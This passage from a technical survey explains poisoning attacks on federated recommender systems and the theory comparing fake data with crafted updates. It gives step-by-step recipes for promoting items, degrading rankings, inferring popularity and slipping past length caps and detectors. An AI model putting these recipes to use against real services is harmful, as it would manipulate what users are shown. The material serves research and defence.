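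A crafted update needn't have this structure. It could contain (−1, −0.5) for film A and (0, −1) for film B, although no user vector points in both directions. With the FedRecAttack limits of 60 rows and 32 numbers per row, the attacker can set 1,920 numbers independently. An honest client's multipliers $c_i$, by contrast, depend only on its user vector and the item vectors the server sent, so once the client has its 30 pairs, the 32 numbers in its user vector determine the whole update.

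The extra freedom matters less to an attacker who wants to promote one item, because that mainly requires changing one row, and a single row always has rank one. To move hundreds of items in hundreds of directions, an attacker needs either the full matrix or many clients with different user vectors, whose updates the server will add together.

### Choosing only the private vector

A milder attack is possible because the server never sees a client's user vector. The client can choose any vector and then follow the training formula exactly. This counts as model poisoning under the definitions used here, but every upload has the same form as an honest client's.

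The client can now point the target's row in any direction and, at least at the start, choose its length. In the worked example, a user vector of length 2 instead of 1 gives a first row of length 1, the same as the capped crafted row, so the crafted row no longer has a twofold advantage.

Later rounds are harder for it. Under the single-item loss, the row pulls the target further out along its present direction with strength

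$$\frac{s\,(1-\sigma(s))}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{0.28}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

whatever vector the client picks. A longer user vector raises the score as well as the row's length, and the multiplier shrinks to match. Once the target's vector has length 2, the pull is at most 0.14, compared with 1 for the crafted row. BPR has a loophole, because its multiplier depends on the difference between two scores. If the client pairs the target with an item that its invented vector scores higher, the multiplier stays above 0.5 and the row can be as long as the client wants. So for promoting a single item, a client that lies only about its private vector can get most of what a capped crafted row offers.

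Rong, He and Chen (2022), in *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios*, present an attack that uses invented user vectors. The attacker draws the vectors from a normal distribution, pairs each with the target item as if that user had chosen it, and uploads the gradient of the average loss, which has the same form as the ordinary training loss.

### When honest updates lose this shape

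The rank-one result holds for one local step in matrix factorisation, without noise or a penalty on large values. Many actual designs do not meet these conditions.

If the phone takes several local steps before it uploads, its user vector changes between steps. Ana's vector moved from (2, 1) to (2.025, 0.95) after one step. The upload is then a sum of terms with slightly different user vectors, and its rank can be as high as the smallest of the number of steps, the number of pairs and the length of the vectors. With a small step size, the uploaded matrix stays close to rank one.

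The noise that honest clients add in the FedRecAttack experiments breaks the result more thoroughly, because it almost surely gives the update full rank. The more noise they add, the harder the underlying line is to see.

A penalty on large values adds a multiple of the item's vector to each row of a client's update. In *LightFR* (2022), a matrix-factorisation design for federated recommenders, each row is the prediction error times the user vector, plus $\lambda$ times the item vector. The server has the item vectors and can obtain $\lambda$, so it can subtract the extra term and recover the rank-one matrix if each client applies the penalty once per item.

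When a neural network computes the scores, as in the recommender in the PipAttack experiments, the gradient for an item passes through the network's layers. Its direction depends on the network's weights and on which units the item activates, so the item gradients are generally no longer multiples of the user vector. Clients also upload gradients for the network itself, which scores every item in the catalogue. Rong and colleagues remark in the FedRecAttack paper that poisoning these shared weights may be simpler and more effective than poisoning item vectors. They left this attack out because it wouldn't work on matrix factorisation, which has no such weights.

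### Degrading the whole recommender

A promotion attack may make little use of the freedom to craft updates. PipAttack notes that one part of its objective, which raises the malicious users' own scores for the target item, imitates fake interactions. An untargeted attack has more use for that freedom because it has to disrupt the ranking of thousands of items at once.

*Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ClusterAttack, which is designed to pull item vectors into a few tight clusters. Items in the same cluster get nearly the same score from any given user, so small disturbances can change their ranking. The attacker knows the training code and the malicious clients' data, but not the aggregation rule or the honest clients' data or updates.

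When the server selects a malicious client, the client sorts the item vectors it has just received into $K$ clusters by a standard method, k-means. It then computes the gradient of

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert \mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{m}_k \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{m}_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$. The row for item $i$ is $2(\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{m}_k)$, and the server's step against this gradient moves the item towards the centre. Suppose films A and B form a cluster and Ana's scores for them are 1.26 and 0.70. With a step size of 0.1, one such update shrinks the distance between the two films by a fifth. The gap between Ana's scores falls from 0.56 to 0.45, and the gap for a user who prefers film B shrinks by the same fraction.

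In a larger cluster, the rows point in as many directions as there are items around the centre, so no single user vector could produce them in one step of matrix factorisation.

To look normal, the client also trains honestly on its own data, measures the lengths of the resulting rows, and shortens the malicious ones to a random limit between the average length and three standard deviations above it. The client checks $L_{\text{attack}}$ after each attack. If the loss mostly rises over a number of rounds, the client uses more clusters, which is an easier goal, and if the loss mostly falls, it uses fewer, which does more damage.

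Yu and colleagues tested the attack with 1% malicious clients and no defence. The table gives the relative loss in HR@5, the accuracy measure, on MovieLens-1M for matrix factorisation and for SASRec, a neural recommender that uses the order of a user's history. A negative number means accuracy rose slightly.

| Attack | Kind | Matrix factorisation | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of training examples | Data | −0.3% | −0.4% |
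| FedAttack | Data | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Random updates with realistic averages and spread | Model | −0.2% | 0.4% |
| Average honest update plus a little noise | Model | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Average honest update plus noise in the opposite direction | Model | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| ClusterAttack | Model | 30.9% | 39.4% |

*FedAttack* (2022) is the strongest of the data attacks in the table. Its malicious clients run the normal training code but present the items furthest from the user's vector as chosen and the closest ones as unchosen. Random updates did no better than flipped labels, so being able to upload any update helps an attacker little without a good way to design one.

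With matrix factorisation, HR@5 fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. Among the roughly 5,980 honest users, the number whose hidden film appeared in their top five dropped from about 212 to 147, a loss of about 30%. The server picked 50 clients per round, and on average only one malicious client took part every two rounds. Halving the number of malicious clients reduced the loss to about 15%, while using five times the original number raised it to 45%.

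Some of this strength probably comes from the number of rows uploaded rather than from the clustering idea. A ClusterAttack client uploads a row for each of the 3,706 films, while the average user has 166 interactions. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, it uploads 40,981 rows, while the average user has 53 interactions. Yu and colleagues limit the length of each malicious row but not the number of rows a client sends, which a server that sees individual updates could count. Their results therefore don't show how much damage ClusterAttack would do under a limit like FedRecAttack's 60 rows.

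## Can fake data do everything a crafted update can?

A crafted update can do anything fake data can, but it is harder to settle whether the reverse is true. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that fake data can match crafted updates in a class of convex models, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Recommenders don't meet the proof's conditions. Later work on other models found that the two attacks are equally harmful in the worst case when measured by loss on honest users' training data, but that crafted updates can do more harm to predictions on new data.

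### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues study a form of federated learning in which each user $n$ has a private copy $\theta_n$ of the model and all users share a global model $\rho$. In its simplest version, training minimises

$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how badly the copies fit their owners' data, and the second pulls the copies and the global model together. In each round, the server sends out $\rho$, each user adjusts their private copy and reports the gradient $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$, and the server moves $\rho$ in the direction opposite to the sum of the reported gradients. As $\lambda$ grows, the copies merge and the scheme becomes ordinary federated learning.

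Besides data poisoning, Farhadkhani and colleagues consider two attacks that count as model poisoning here. In a model attack, the user sets the private copy to a chosen value and reports the correct gradient for it. In a gradient attack, the user can report any gradient.

The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, the step size is constant and the system has a property called local PAC* learning (from "probably approximately correct"). With this property, a user who supplies enough honest data ends up with a private copy as close as desired to their preferred model, whatever data the others supply. Linear and logistic regression both have it. Under these assumptions, a gradient attack whose reports converge can bring the global model to a given target if and only if fake data can bring it as close as desired to that target.

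The proof converts a gradient attack into a model attack, then converts the model attack into fake data. A model with one parameter can illustrate these steps. Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose nine honest users have so much data that the parameter stays at 0 in their copies of the model. A tenth user wants the global model's parameter to be 1.

1. At $\rho = 1$ each honest user reports a gradient of 2, for a total of 18. The attacker can hold the global model there by reporting −18.
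2. A user whose private copy is 10 would correctly report 2 × (1 − 10) = −18. So setting the copy to 10 has the same effect. Convexity ensures that a point where all the gradients cancel is a minimum.
3. The attacker makes up questions, answers them as a model with parameter 10 would, and keeps adding such data until normal training produces a copy close to 10. Local PAC* learning guarantees that this works, and a continuity argument shows that the global model then ends up close to 1.

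The other direction is easy, because the attacker could simply have set the private copy to whatever value the fake data produces.

The theorem compares only the models that the attacks converge to. A gradient attack may reach the same model sooner, and the fake dataset may have to be enormous. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that never converge. The capped rows in the earlier example push an item's score up for as long as training lasts, so there is no end point for fake data to match.

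### How much fake data the attack needs

For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a single data point is enough. In their construction, the point's query (its input) grows in proportion to the number of users $N$, and its answer in proportion to $N^2$. The table applies this to the example above, with all but one user honest. The last column shows that a smaller point also works, although its answer still has to grow with $N$.

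| Users | Private copy the attacker needs | Query | Answer | Answer if the query is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 181 | 28 |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 19,801 | 298 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 1,998,001 | 2,998 |

A simple outlier check would catch such values, but Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the attacker can spread the effect over about $N^2$ data points with queries of ordinary size.

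The attacker first has to know the honest users' total gradient, which the server doesn't send to anyone. The same paper's counter-gradient attack estimates it from the last change in the global model. In the film example, film A moved from (0.5, 0) to (0.56, 0.07) with a step size of 0.1, so a client that had sent nothing for film A could work out that the other rows added up to (−0.6, −0.7). The attacker then reports whatever gradient would bring the model to the target if the other clients sent the same gradients again. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that this attack reaches any target when the pull term is the squared one above and the step size is small enough. It would probably work less well in a recommender that picks a new 5% of clients each round, since the honest rows for an unpopular item could come from different people the next time.

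They tried the whole chain on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and an eleventh user, the attacker, wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker generated images close to the boundaries between digits, because labels there give the most information about where the boundaries lie. With 2,000 such images against the 60,000 honest ones, the global model learned the attacker's labels. However, the generated images had pixel values outside the valid range. A version restricted to valid pixel values was equally effective but needed significantly more images.

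Making the pull term grow with the distance between $\rho$ and $\theta_n$, instead of its square, stopped the counter-gradient attack in an MNIST test. With this change, a correctly computed user gradient can't be longer than $\lambda$, so the server can ignore any longer gradient. The equivalence theorem also covers this version, so the cap limits both fake data and crafted gradients.

The theorem also implies that known limits on defences against crafted updates apply to fake data. If $F$ of $N$ users are attackers and $F$ is at least half of $N$, no algorithm can guarantee anything about the result. With fewer attackers, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model will be closer to the honest users' average than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With 5 attackers among 100 users, this distance is 5.3% of the largest disagreement.

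This limit matters most where honest users differ a lot. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders are such a case, because they learn from unverified people with very different tastes. Short histories increase the differences between users. If a user supplies $m$ records and the model has $d$ parameters, random variation alone typically moves the user's gradient away from what unlimited data would give by a distance proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$. When $m$ is small, even two people with identical tastes can send the server quite different gradients.

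### Do the premises hold for a recommender?

Matrix factorisation isn't convex. Suppose a user and an item each have a vector of one number, and the correct score is their product, 1. Setting both numbers to 1 fits perfectly, and so does setting both to −1. Halfway between these solutions, both numbers are 0 and the score is 0, so the loss is higher there than at either solution, which can't happen with a convex loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues exclude neural networks for a related reason. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters. They address this by training only the last layer and freezing the rest.

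The corresponding step in matrix factorisation is to freeze the user vectors. Fitting an item's vector to ratings is then a linear regression, with the user vectors as queries and the ratings as answers. But local PAC* learning still fails, because it requires that one user can determine the entire shared model by supplying more data. With 32 numbers per vector, the item vectors for MovieLens-1M contain 118,592 numbers, while a user can supply at most 3,706 yes-or-no answers, one for each film.

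The limited range of answers also restricts what fake data can do. Suppose 18 honest users, all with the vector 1, have rated a film 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The film's vector is a single number, and squared-error training has set it to 0. The attacker wants to move it to 1, where the honest gradients add up to 18. A fake user with vector $q$ who rates the film 5 contributes $q(q-5)$, which offsets at most 6.25 of that total, at $q = 2.5$. If the service records only a yes, counted as 1, a fake user can offset at most 0.25.

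| What each malicious client sends | Clients needed to move the film to 1 |
|---|---|
| A crafted row of unlimited length | 1 |
| A rating of 5, with an invented user vector of 2.5 | 3 |
| A rating of 5, with a user vector of 1 | 5 |
| A yes, with an invented user vector of 0.5 | 72 |
| A yes, with a user vector of 1 | No number is enough |

An attacker who can only submit fake data can often match a crafted update by using more accounts, but the number needed depends heavily on what the service records. Inventing the user vector helps a lot, but only a federated client can do that. BPR sets no target score, so there is no score at which a fake interaction stops having an effect, but the effect shrinks as the score rises.

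The fixed catalogue restricts the attacker further, because a fake user has to pick from existing items, whereas the efficient MNIST attack used images crafted for the purpose. The theorem also assumes that one user can supply unlimited data. For the 3,753 users of Steam-200K, $N^2$ is about 14 million, but the catalogue has 5,134 games and the average user has interacted with 31. An operator who can read the histories would notice an account with thousands of games, but in a federated system the operator can at most count the rows a client uploads.

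### Fake data against neural networks

Fake data may still be effective against a model the theorem doesn't cover. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests this on neural networks that classify small colour photographs. Earlier comparisons favoured gradient attackers, who could react to the model at every step, while data poisoners prepared their data only once. Bouaziz and colleagues let both react at every step. Their attacker knows the model's current parameters and has a separate sample of similar photographs, but doesn't see the honest data in each batch.

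Their method adapts gradient inversion, which researchers had used to reconstruct private training data from its gradient. The attacker first designs a malicious gradient, then searches for images whose correctly computed gradient is as close to it as possible. An exact match may not exist, because an image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network.

Little is Enough, the most successful malicious gradient in these tests, is the average honest gradient shifted by a multiple of its standard deviation. The table gives the best accuracy the network reached on validation images. Guessing gives 10%. Without an attack, the network reached 67.1% when trained with Adam, an update rule that normalises the gradients. SGD is the plain update rule used in the earlier examples.

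| Update rule and share of poison | Crafted gradients | Fake images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 1% | 10.2% | 3 of 4 runs diverged |
| Adam, 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
| Adam, 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

With SGD, a small amount of fake data could wreck a neural network, which Bouaziz and colleagues believe nobody had shown before. With Adam, crafted gradients still destroyed the model, but fake images mainly slowed training. At 20% poison, the network took 22 epochs (passes over the data) to reach its best accuracy, instead of 4. Two other malicious gradients, one meant to reverse training and one to stall it, also ruined the model when sent directly. With SGD and 1% poison, fake images made to imitate those gradients slowed training only slightly.

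Bouaziz and colleagues also varied which images the attacker could use. The attack was strongest with arbitrary pixel values, weaker with valid ones, and weakest when each fake image had to be almost identical to a real one. Interactions are much more constrained than any of these images, because each is a yes or no about an existing item. An inversion attack on a recommender would therefore probably match its target gradient less closely. The attacker would also need new fake data in every round, which is easy for a client whose data nobody sees but not for someone whose false interactions are stored in the operator's database.

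### Equal harm in training, unequal harm on new data

If fake data is the only realistic threat, defending against arbitrary updates might seem excessive. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that in one sense it isn't. They consider $n$ workers, the machines that compute updates, of which $f$ are corrupt. Let $\zeta^2$ measure how much the honest workers' gradients differ, and $\mu$ how steep the loss is away from its minimum. Fake data alone can force any method of this kind to end with an excess training loss of order

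$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

A suitable defence achieves the same order against arbitrary updates. Workers average their gradients over time, and the server combines these averages with a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate. The result covers some non-convex losses and requires fewer than half of the workers to be corrupt.

The argument for the lower limit shows why fake data is enough. Suppose eight of ten users have data that favours the value 0 and two have data that favours 8. If the two are attackers, the right answer is the honest users' average, 0. If the two are honest users with unusual data and two of the other eight are attackers, that average is 2. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 1 in one of them. The attackers only have to pass for honest users with unusual tastes, and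 a fake history can do that.

The same paper compares fully fake datasets with false records scattered through honest ones. The damage from scattered records doesn't depend on $\zeta$, so for the same fraction of false data, fully fake datasets do more damage than scattered records when honest users differ a lot.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measured something else, the generalisation error, which is the difference between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. They studied a server that averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree best and discards the rest. For convex losses, they proved that crafted updates can cause a larger generalisation error than any fixed fake data once corrupt workers make up at least a third of the total. The ratio is at least of the order

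$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}$$

With 15 workers, this expression is 2 when 5 are corrupt and about 3 when 7 are. In simulations with 15 workers, crafted updates also did more harm than fake data when fewer than a third of the workers were corrupt, but Boudou and colleagues couldn't prove a gap of this kind in that range.

Their proof relies on how sensitive the trained model is to one honest record. An attacker who crafts updates can watch the messages and change its behavior completely if a single honest record changes, so two almost identical datasets can produce very different models. Under their definition, a data poisoner must fix its dataset before training starts, and the smoothness of the loss limits how sharply its gradients can change.

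The two results are compatible. Training loss depends on how well the server estimates the right direction in each round, and a fake user can distort that estimate as badly as a forged update can. Generalisation depends on sensitivity to individual records, and there it matters that an attacker who forges updates is free to react. Boudou and colleagues also note that the 2022 equivalence theorem applies to plain averaging, not to robust rules.

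Controlling a third of all clients is unrealistic in a large recommender, but sparse aggregation makes it more realistic to control a third of the clients updating a single item. An unpopular game in Steam-200K gets rows from around 22 honest clients, so 11 malicious ones would make up a third of those updating it. A poisoner who chooses new fake data in every round also falls outside Boudou and colleagues' definition, so their limit on the damage from fake data may not apply.

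### When a plain average is safer

The difference between the attacks also affects which defence works. A single crafted update can move a plain average anywhere, so researchers usually treat averaging as the vulnerable baseline. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging can nevertheless be more robust than aggregators designed to resist attacks when the fake data is restricted to label poisoning, in which the inputs are genuine and only the labels are false. In a recommender, this roughly corresponds to swapping chosen and unchosen items.

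False labels can change a gradient by only a limited amount. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average, $\xi$ the largest distance for an honest worker, and $\delta$ the share of poisoned workers. Peng and colleagues proved that plain averaging leaves an error of order $\delta^2 A^2$. A robust rule's error grows with $\xi^2$ instead, because the rule can misclassify unusual honest workers as attackers. When workers' data differ greatly, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, and the errors compare as follows.

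| Aggregation rule | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2 \xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2 \xi^2 / (1-2\delta)^2$ |
| FABA, which removes outliers one by one | $\delta^2 \xi^2 / (1-3\delta)^2$ |
| Centred clipping, which shortens deviations from a reference point | $\delta \xi^2$ |

No practical algorithm can do better than the order in the first row. When 30% of workers are poisoned, the extra factor is 6.25 for the trimmed mean and 100 for FABA.

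In experiments by Peng and colleagues, one of ten workers had false labels. Plain averaging gave the most accurate classifier when each worker held images of a single digit. When all workers had similar data, a simple classifier did noticeably worse with plain averaging than with the robust rules. So averaging does better only if honest workers' data differ enough. That is plausible for recommender users, but the experiments tested only image classifiers.

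*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to systems in which clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of with a server. The error of a weighted average depends on the share of poisoned clients in the whole network, whereas the error of a robust rule depends on the largest share among any honest client's neighbours. In one test network, where these shares were 1/10 and 1/3, the weighted average was the most accurate when clients held very different data.

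These findings don't make averaging a safe default. They depend on $A$ being limited, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that label poisoning is far from the worst that fake data can do. An operator could rely on a plain average only after ruling out crafted updates, for example by making clients prove that they computed their updates correctly.

### FedAttack, on the border between the two

In *FedAttack*, each malicious client is a real user's device that the attacker has taken over. The client labels the user's worst matches as chosen and the best as unchosen, then computes its gradient correctly from these false samples. If the user's history contains $K$ chosen items, the client takes $K$ items of each kind from the catalogue, pairs them at random, and uploads the resulting BPR gradient unaltered. In the next round, it searches again with the new item vectors.

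BPR's multiplier explains why these samples are effective. Suppose Ana's best match scores 3 and her worst −2.5. If the client labels the worst as chosen and the best as not chosen, the score difference is −5.5 and the multiplier is 0.996. An honest pair whose chosen item scores 4 points higher has a multiplier of 0.018, so for the same user vector, the false pair's gradient on the item vectors is about 55 times as large. Fixed fake interactions have less effect as the model learns them, but this client keeps finding new pairs that the model gets wrong.

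*FedAttack* is model poisoning under the strict definition, even though each upload has the form of an honest one. Researchers tend to group it with data poisoning because it changes only the samples. But someone who could only add interactions to a central service couldn't carry it out, because the operator would draw the unchosen items itself, compute the user's vector from the false history, and keep the same interactions from one round to the next.

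FedAttack tests its attack on two neural recommenders: NCF, which works from user and item vectors, and BERT4Rec, which reads a user's history in order. The table gives HR@5, the accuracy measure, for honest users. The crafted-update attacks in the comparison add noise to the average honest update, and the last column shows results for the most damaging one.

| Dataset and recommender | No attack | FedAttack, 1% malicious | FedAttack, 5% malicious | Best crafted attack, 5% malicious |
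|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | 1.35% | 1.24% | 1.09% | 1.20% |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 5.50% | 5.11% | 4.59% | 5.01% |
| Amazon beauty, NCF | 1.25% | 1.12% | 0.98% | 1.10% |
| Amazon beauty, BERT4Rec | 1.59% | 1.37% | 1.22% | 1.39% |

At 5%, accuracy falls by 17% to 23% of its original value. In the first row, however, this means the hidden film appeared in the top five for about 63 of some 5,740 honest users, down from 77.

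*FedAttack* did more damage than the crafted updates in every row because the crafted attacks, which came from general federated learning, were poorly suited to these recommenders. Correctly computed gradients can't be more powerful than crafted updates, since a model poisoner could upload the same ones. In the later ClusterAttack experiments, which used other recommenders, crafted attacks of the same type did more damage than *FedAttack*.

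*FedAttack* was also hard to filter out. In the MovieLens test, limiting the length of each client's gradient stopped all the other attacks but not this one. A server-side detector trained on examples of malicious gradients weakened every attack, but *FedAttack* remained the most damaging. When the researchers plotted the gradients, most of the outliers came from honest clients. A malicious client's false "chosen" items resemble the real choices of people with short histories, whose next choice often has little in common with their earlier ones.

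## What attackers lose when interactions stay private, and how they compensate

PipAttack (Zhang et al.) and FedRecAttack (Rong et al.) both report that federated recommenders were considered safe when researchers began to attack them. The reasoning was that nobody can design good fake profiles without data. The strongest attacks on central systems assumed that the attacker saw the whole interaction table or, according to FedRecAttack, more than 20% of it. In a federated system, not even the operator sees that table. Attacks on federated image classifiers didn't carry over either, because they assumed that the attacker held the complete model, and a federated recommender keeps the user vectors private.

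### What the item vectors give away

It is possible to say exactly what the attacker is missing. Suppose the aim is to raise the average score of target item $t$ among the honest users $U$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, write the ideal malicious row as

$$\mathbf{g}_t = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{\partial \hat{x}_{ut}}{\partial \mathbf{v}_t}$$

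In matrix factorisation the score is $\mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{v}_t$, so its derivative with respect to $\mathbf{v}_t$ is $\mathbf{w}_u$, and the expression reduces to minus the average user vector. The attacker needs only the direction of that average, not a record of what any particular person watched.

The attacker needs only a rough guess at the direction. If the row's length is capped, the rise in the average score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the attacker's guess and the true average user vector, so a guess that is 45 degrees off still achieves 71% of the best possible rise. Suppose Ana's vector is (2, 1) and Ben's is (1, −0.5), so their average is (1.5, 0.25). An attacker who guesses (1, 0) and moves the target by 0.1 in that direction adds 0.2 to Ana's score and 0.1 to Ben's, for a total of 0.3. The best direction would have added 0.304. But if users' vectors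 pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be near zero, and no position of the target would score highly with every user.

Clients receive plenty of information for such a guess. Zhang and colleagues' paper on the PIECK attack lists the minimum any participant must know, which is the model's structure, the learning rate, and the current item vectors in each round it joins. The server can't easily withhold the item vectors, because the phone needs them to train and to rank items. If each round samples 10% of clients, as in the PipAttack experiments, at least one of six malicious clients (about 0.1% of the users in MovieLens-1M) would receive the vectors in 47% of rounds. With sixty malicious clients, at least one would receive them in nearly every round.

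These item vectors contain approximate information about the users. Each honest row is a multiple of some user's vector, so training builds the item vectors out of user vectors. Training moves a popular film's vector towards those of many users, and moves an obscure game's vector mostly away from those of users whose phones sampled it as an unchosen item. After enough rounds, popular items should lie on the same side as the average user and unpopular ones on the opposite side. Most of the attacks below exploit some version of this pattern.

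The attacks in this section all assume that a server sends every selected client the same item vectors. In a peer-to-peer recommender, which has no server, a malicious client receives only what its neighbours send, so it learns about fewer people but may learn more about each. If neighbours exchange raw gradients, the client may be able to work out its neighbours' ratings, as the server can in Chai and colleagues' proof. Its crafted rows also reach a few neighbours at full strength and everyone else only through those neighbours. That can help the attacker locally because malicious clients can make up a larger share of one client's neighbours than of the whole network, as in Peng and colleagues' test network. Every peer still holds item vectors, so methods that infer popularity from them should also work, though an attack would probably take longer to reach the whole network.

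### Moving the target next to popular items

PipAttack makes an obscure item's vector resemble those of popular items, so that the item benefits from popularity bias. The malicious clients choose their updates to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{exp}} + \alpha L_{\text{pop}} + \gamma L_{\text{dis}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between three objectives:

- Explicit promotion, $L_{\text{exp}} = -\sum_c \ln \hat{x}_{ct}$, raises the target's score for the malicious clients $c$ themselves. Scores here lie between 0 and 1.
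- Popularity obfuscation, $L_{\text{pop}} = -\ln f_{\text{top}}(\mathbf{v}_t)$, raises the probability that a classifier $f$ puts the target in the most popular class.
- The distance constraint, $L_{\text{dis}}$, adds up how far each crafted update lies from the average update that the malicious clients would have sent honestly.

The classifier is a small neural network that the attacker trains on the downloaded item vectors to predict three popularity levels: the top 10% of items, the next 35% and the rest. It worked well on the recommender's vectors, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed items and false alarms) above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues preferred it to copying one popular item, because different users like different popular items and the attacker can't tell who likes which.

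The attacker has to get the popularity labels from outside the system. Zhang and colleagues point to play counts, sales figures and page views, which many services publish. Their datasets contained no such figures, so they computed the labels from the full interaction table. The experiments therefore show how much accurate labels help an attacker, and a real attacker's labels would be less accurate.

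Popularity information can reduce the number of malicious clients an attacker needs. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, with 20% malicious clients, PipAttack without the popularity objective still got the target into every user's top five, but took several epochs longer. Removing explicit promotion weakened the attack much more. When Rong and colleagues repeated the attack on MovieLens-1M with 10% malicious clients, or about 600, explicit promotion alone achieved an ER@5 of 0, while the full PipAttack achieved 95%. At 20%, both achieved 100%. The two studies also reported different effects on recommendation accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that it stayed competitive, whereas in Rong and colleagues' runs HR@10 fell from 59% to 44%.

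A service could hide its sales figures, but PIECK recovers popularity from the training process. In a system that adds up the clients' rows, a film that appears on 20 phones in a round usually moves further than one that appears on a single phone. Popular items also take longer to settle, because more people's preferences pull on them. A PIECK client therefore measures how far each item has moved since its last look,

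$$\Delta_i = \lVert \mathbf{v}_i^{\,r} - \mathbf{v}_i^{\,r-1} \rVert$$

adds up two such measurements, and takes the items with the largest totals. Three downloads are enough. On MovieLens-100K, a few unpopular films were among the 50 fastest movers in rounds 4 and 8, but by round 20 nearly all of the 50 were popular. The signal should be much weaker if the server averages each item's rows instead of adding them, since 20 phones would then move a film no further than one.

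One version of PIECK uses the list as PipAttack does, by turning the target's vector towards those of the popular items. Popular items come in several kinds, and a plain average would let the largest kind dominate. So the attack separates the popular items whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as the target's from those whose vectors point away, and uses both groups to adjust the target. Zhang and colleagues expect this version to become less effective late in training, as recommendations become more personal and even the most popular items no longer suit everyone.

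PoisonFRS, the attack by Yin and colleagues, needs no outside figures or history of downloads. It assumes that most items are unpopular, so the average of all item vectors resembles an unpopular item and popular items should differ from it most. The attacker computes each item's dot product with the average and treats the five items with the smallest results as popular.

Suppose a catalogue has four obscure films at (−0.5, 0) and a hit at (1, 0.5). The average is (−0.2, 0.1). Its dot product with each obscure film is 0.1 and with the hit is −0.15, so the rule picks the hit. PoisonFRS then averages the chosen vectors, multiplies the result by 10, which gives (10, 5) here, and uploads whatever row would move the target to that point. Ana's score for the hit is 2.5, and her score for the target becomes 25.

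The attack's effect comes mostly from the multiplication. Without it, the target is just another popular item, and Yin and colleagues found that its exposure was low. But the multiplication also lowers the target's score for anyone who dislikes the popular items. A user with vector (−1, 0) would score the target at −10 and never see it. This may explain why the results plateau on Yelp, where about four fake users among 14,575 real ones got the target into 72% of top-five lists and about 73 got it into 77%, since extra fake users can't change the tastes of the remaining quarter. On Steam-200K, where tastes are apparently more alike, a single fake user (0.03% of the users) got the target into 98% of lists.

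The timing results support the idea that the item vectors gradually absorb information about users. By default, the attack began at round 50 of 300. On Yelp, starting at round 150 or 200 worked better because by then the vectors separated popular from unpopular items more clearly. Starting much later left too little time to move the target.

Each fake user also sends rows for the 59 other items that have drifted furthest since the attack began, pushing them back towards their old positions. Yin and colleagues intended this partly to keep rivals from overtaking the target, but changing the number of such items between 0 and 199 made hardly any difference, so they mostly serve as camouflage. Unlike FedRecAttack, however, PoisonFRS does not limit the length of the target's row.

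### Estimating users, or inventing them

FedRecAttack tries to recover the missing user vectors themselves. Many platforms keep clicks and purchases private but show likes, follows and comments. Rong and colleagues assume that the attacker can see 1% of all interactions in this way. Call this public part $D'$. The attacker holds the downloaded item vectors $V$ fixed and fits user vectors to the public part with the ordinary BPR loss:

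$$\widetilde{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; L_{\text{BPR}}(W, V; D')$$

The next step is to find updates that maximise the target's exposure, within the caps on rows and row length described earlier. The attacker can't plan several rounds ahead, because that would require predicting the honest clients' updates, so FedRecAttack optimises one round at a time. Like the attack of Fang and colleagues, it also replaces the exposure ratio with a smooth loss. If $m_u$ is the lowest score in user $u$'s current top $K$, leaving out the targets, the loss for one user and one target is

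$$g(m_u - \hat{x}_{ut}), \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ e^{x} - 1 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

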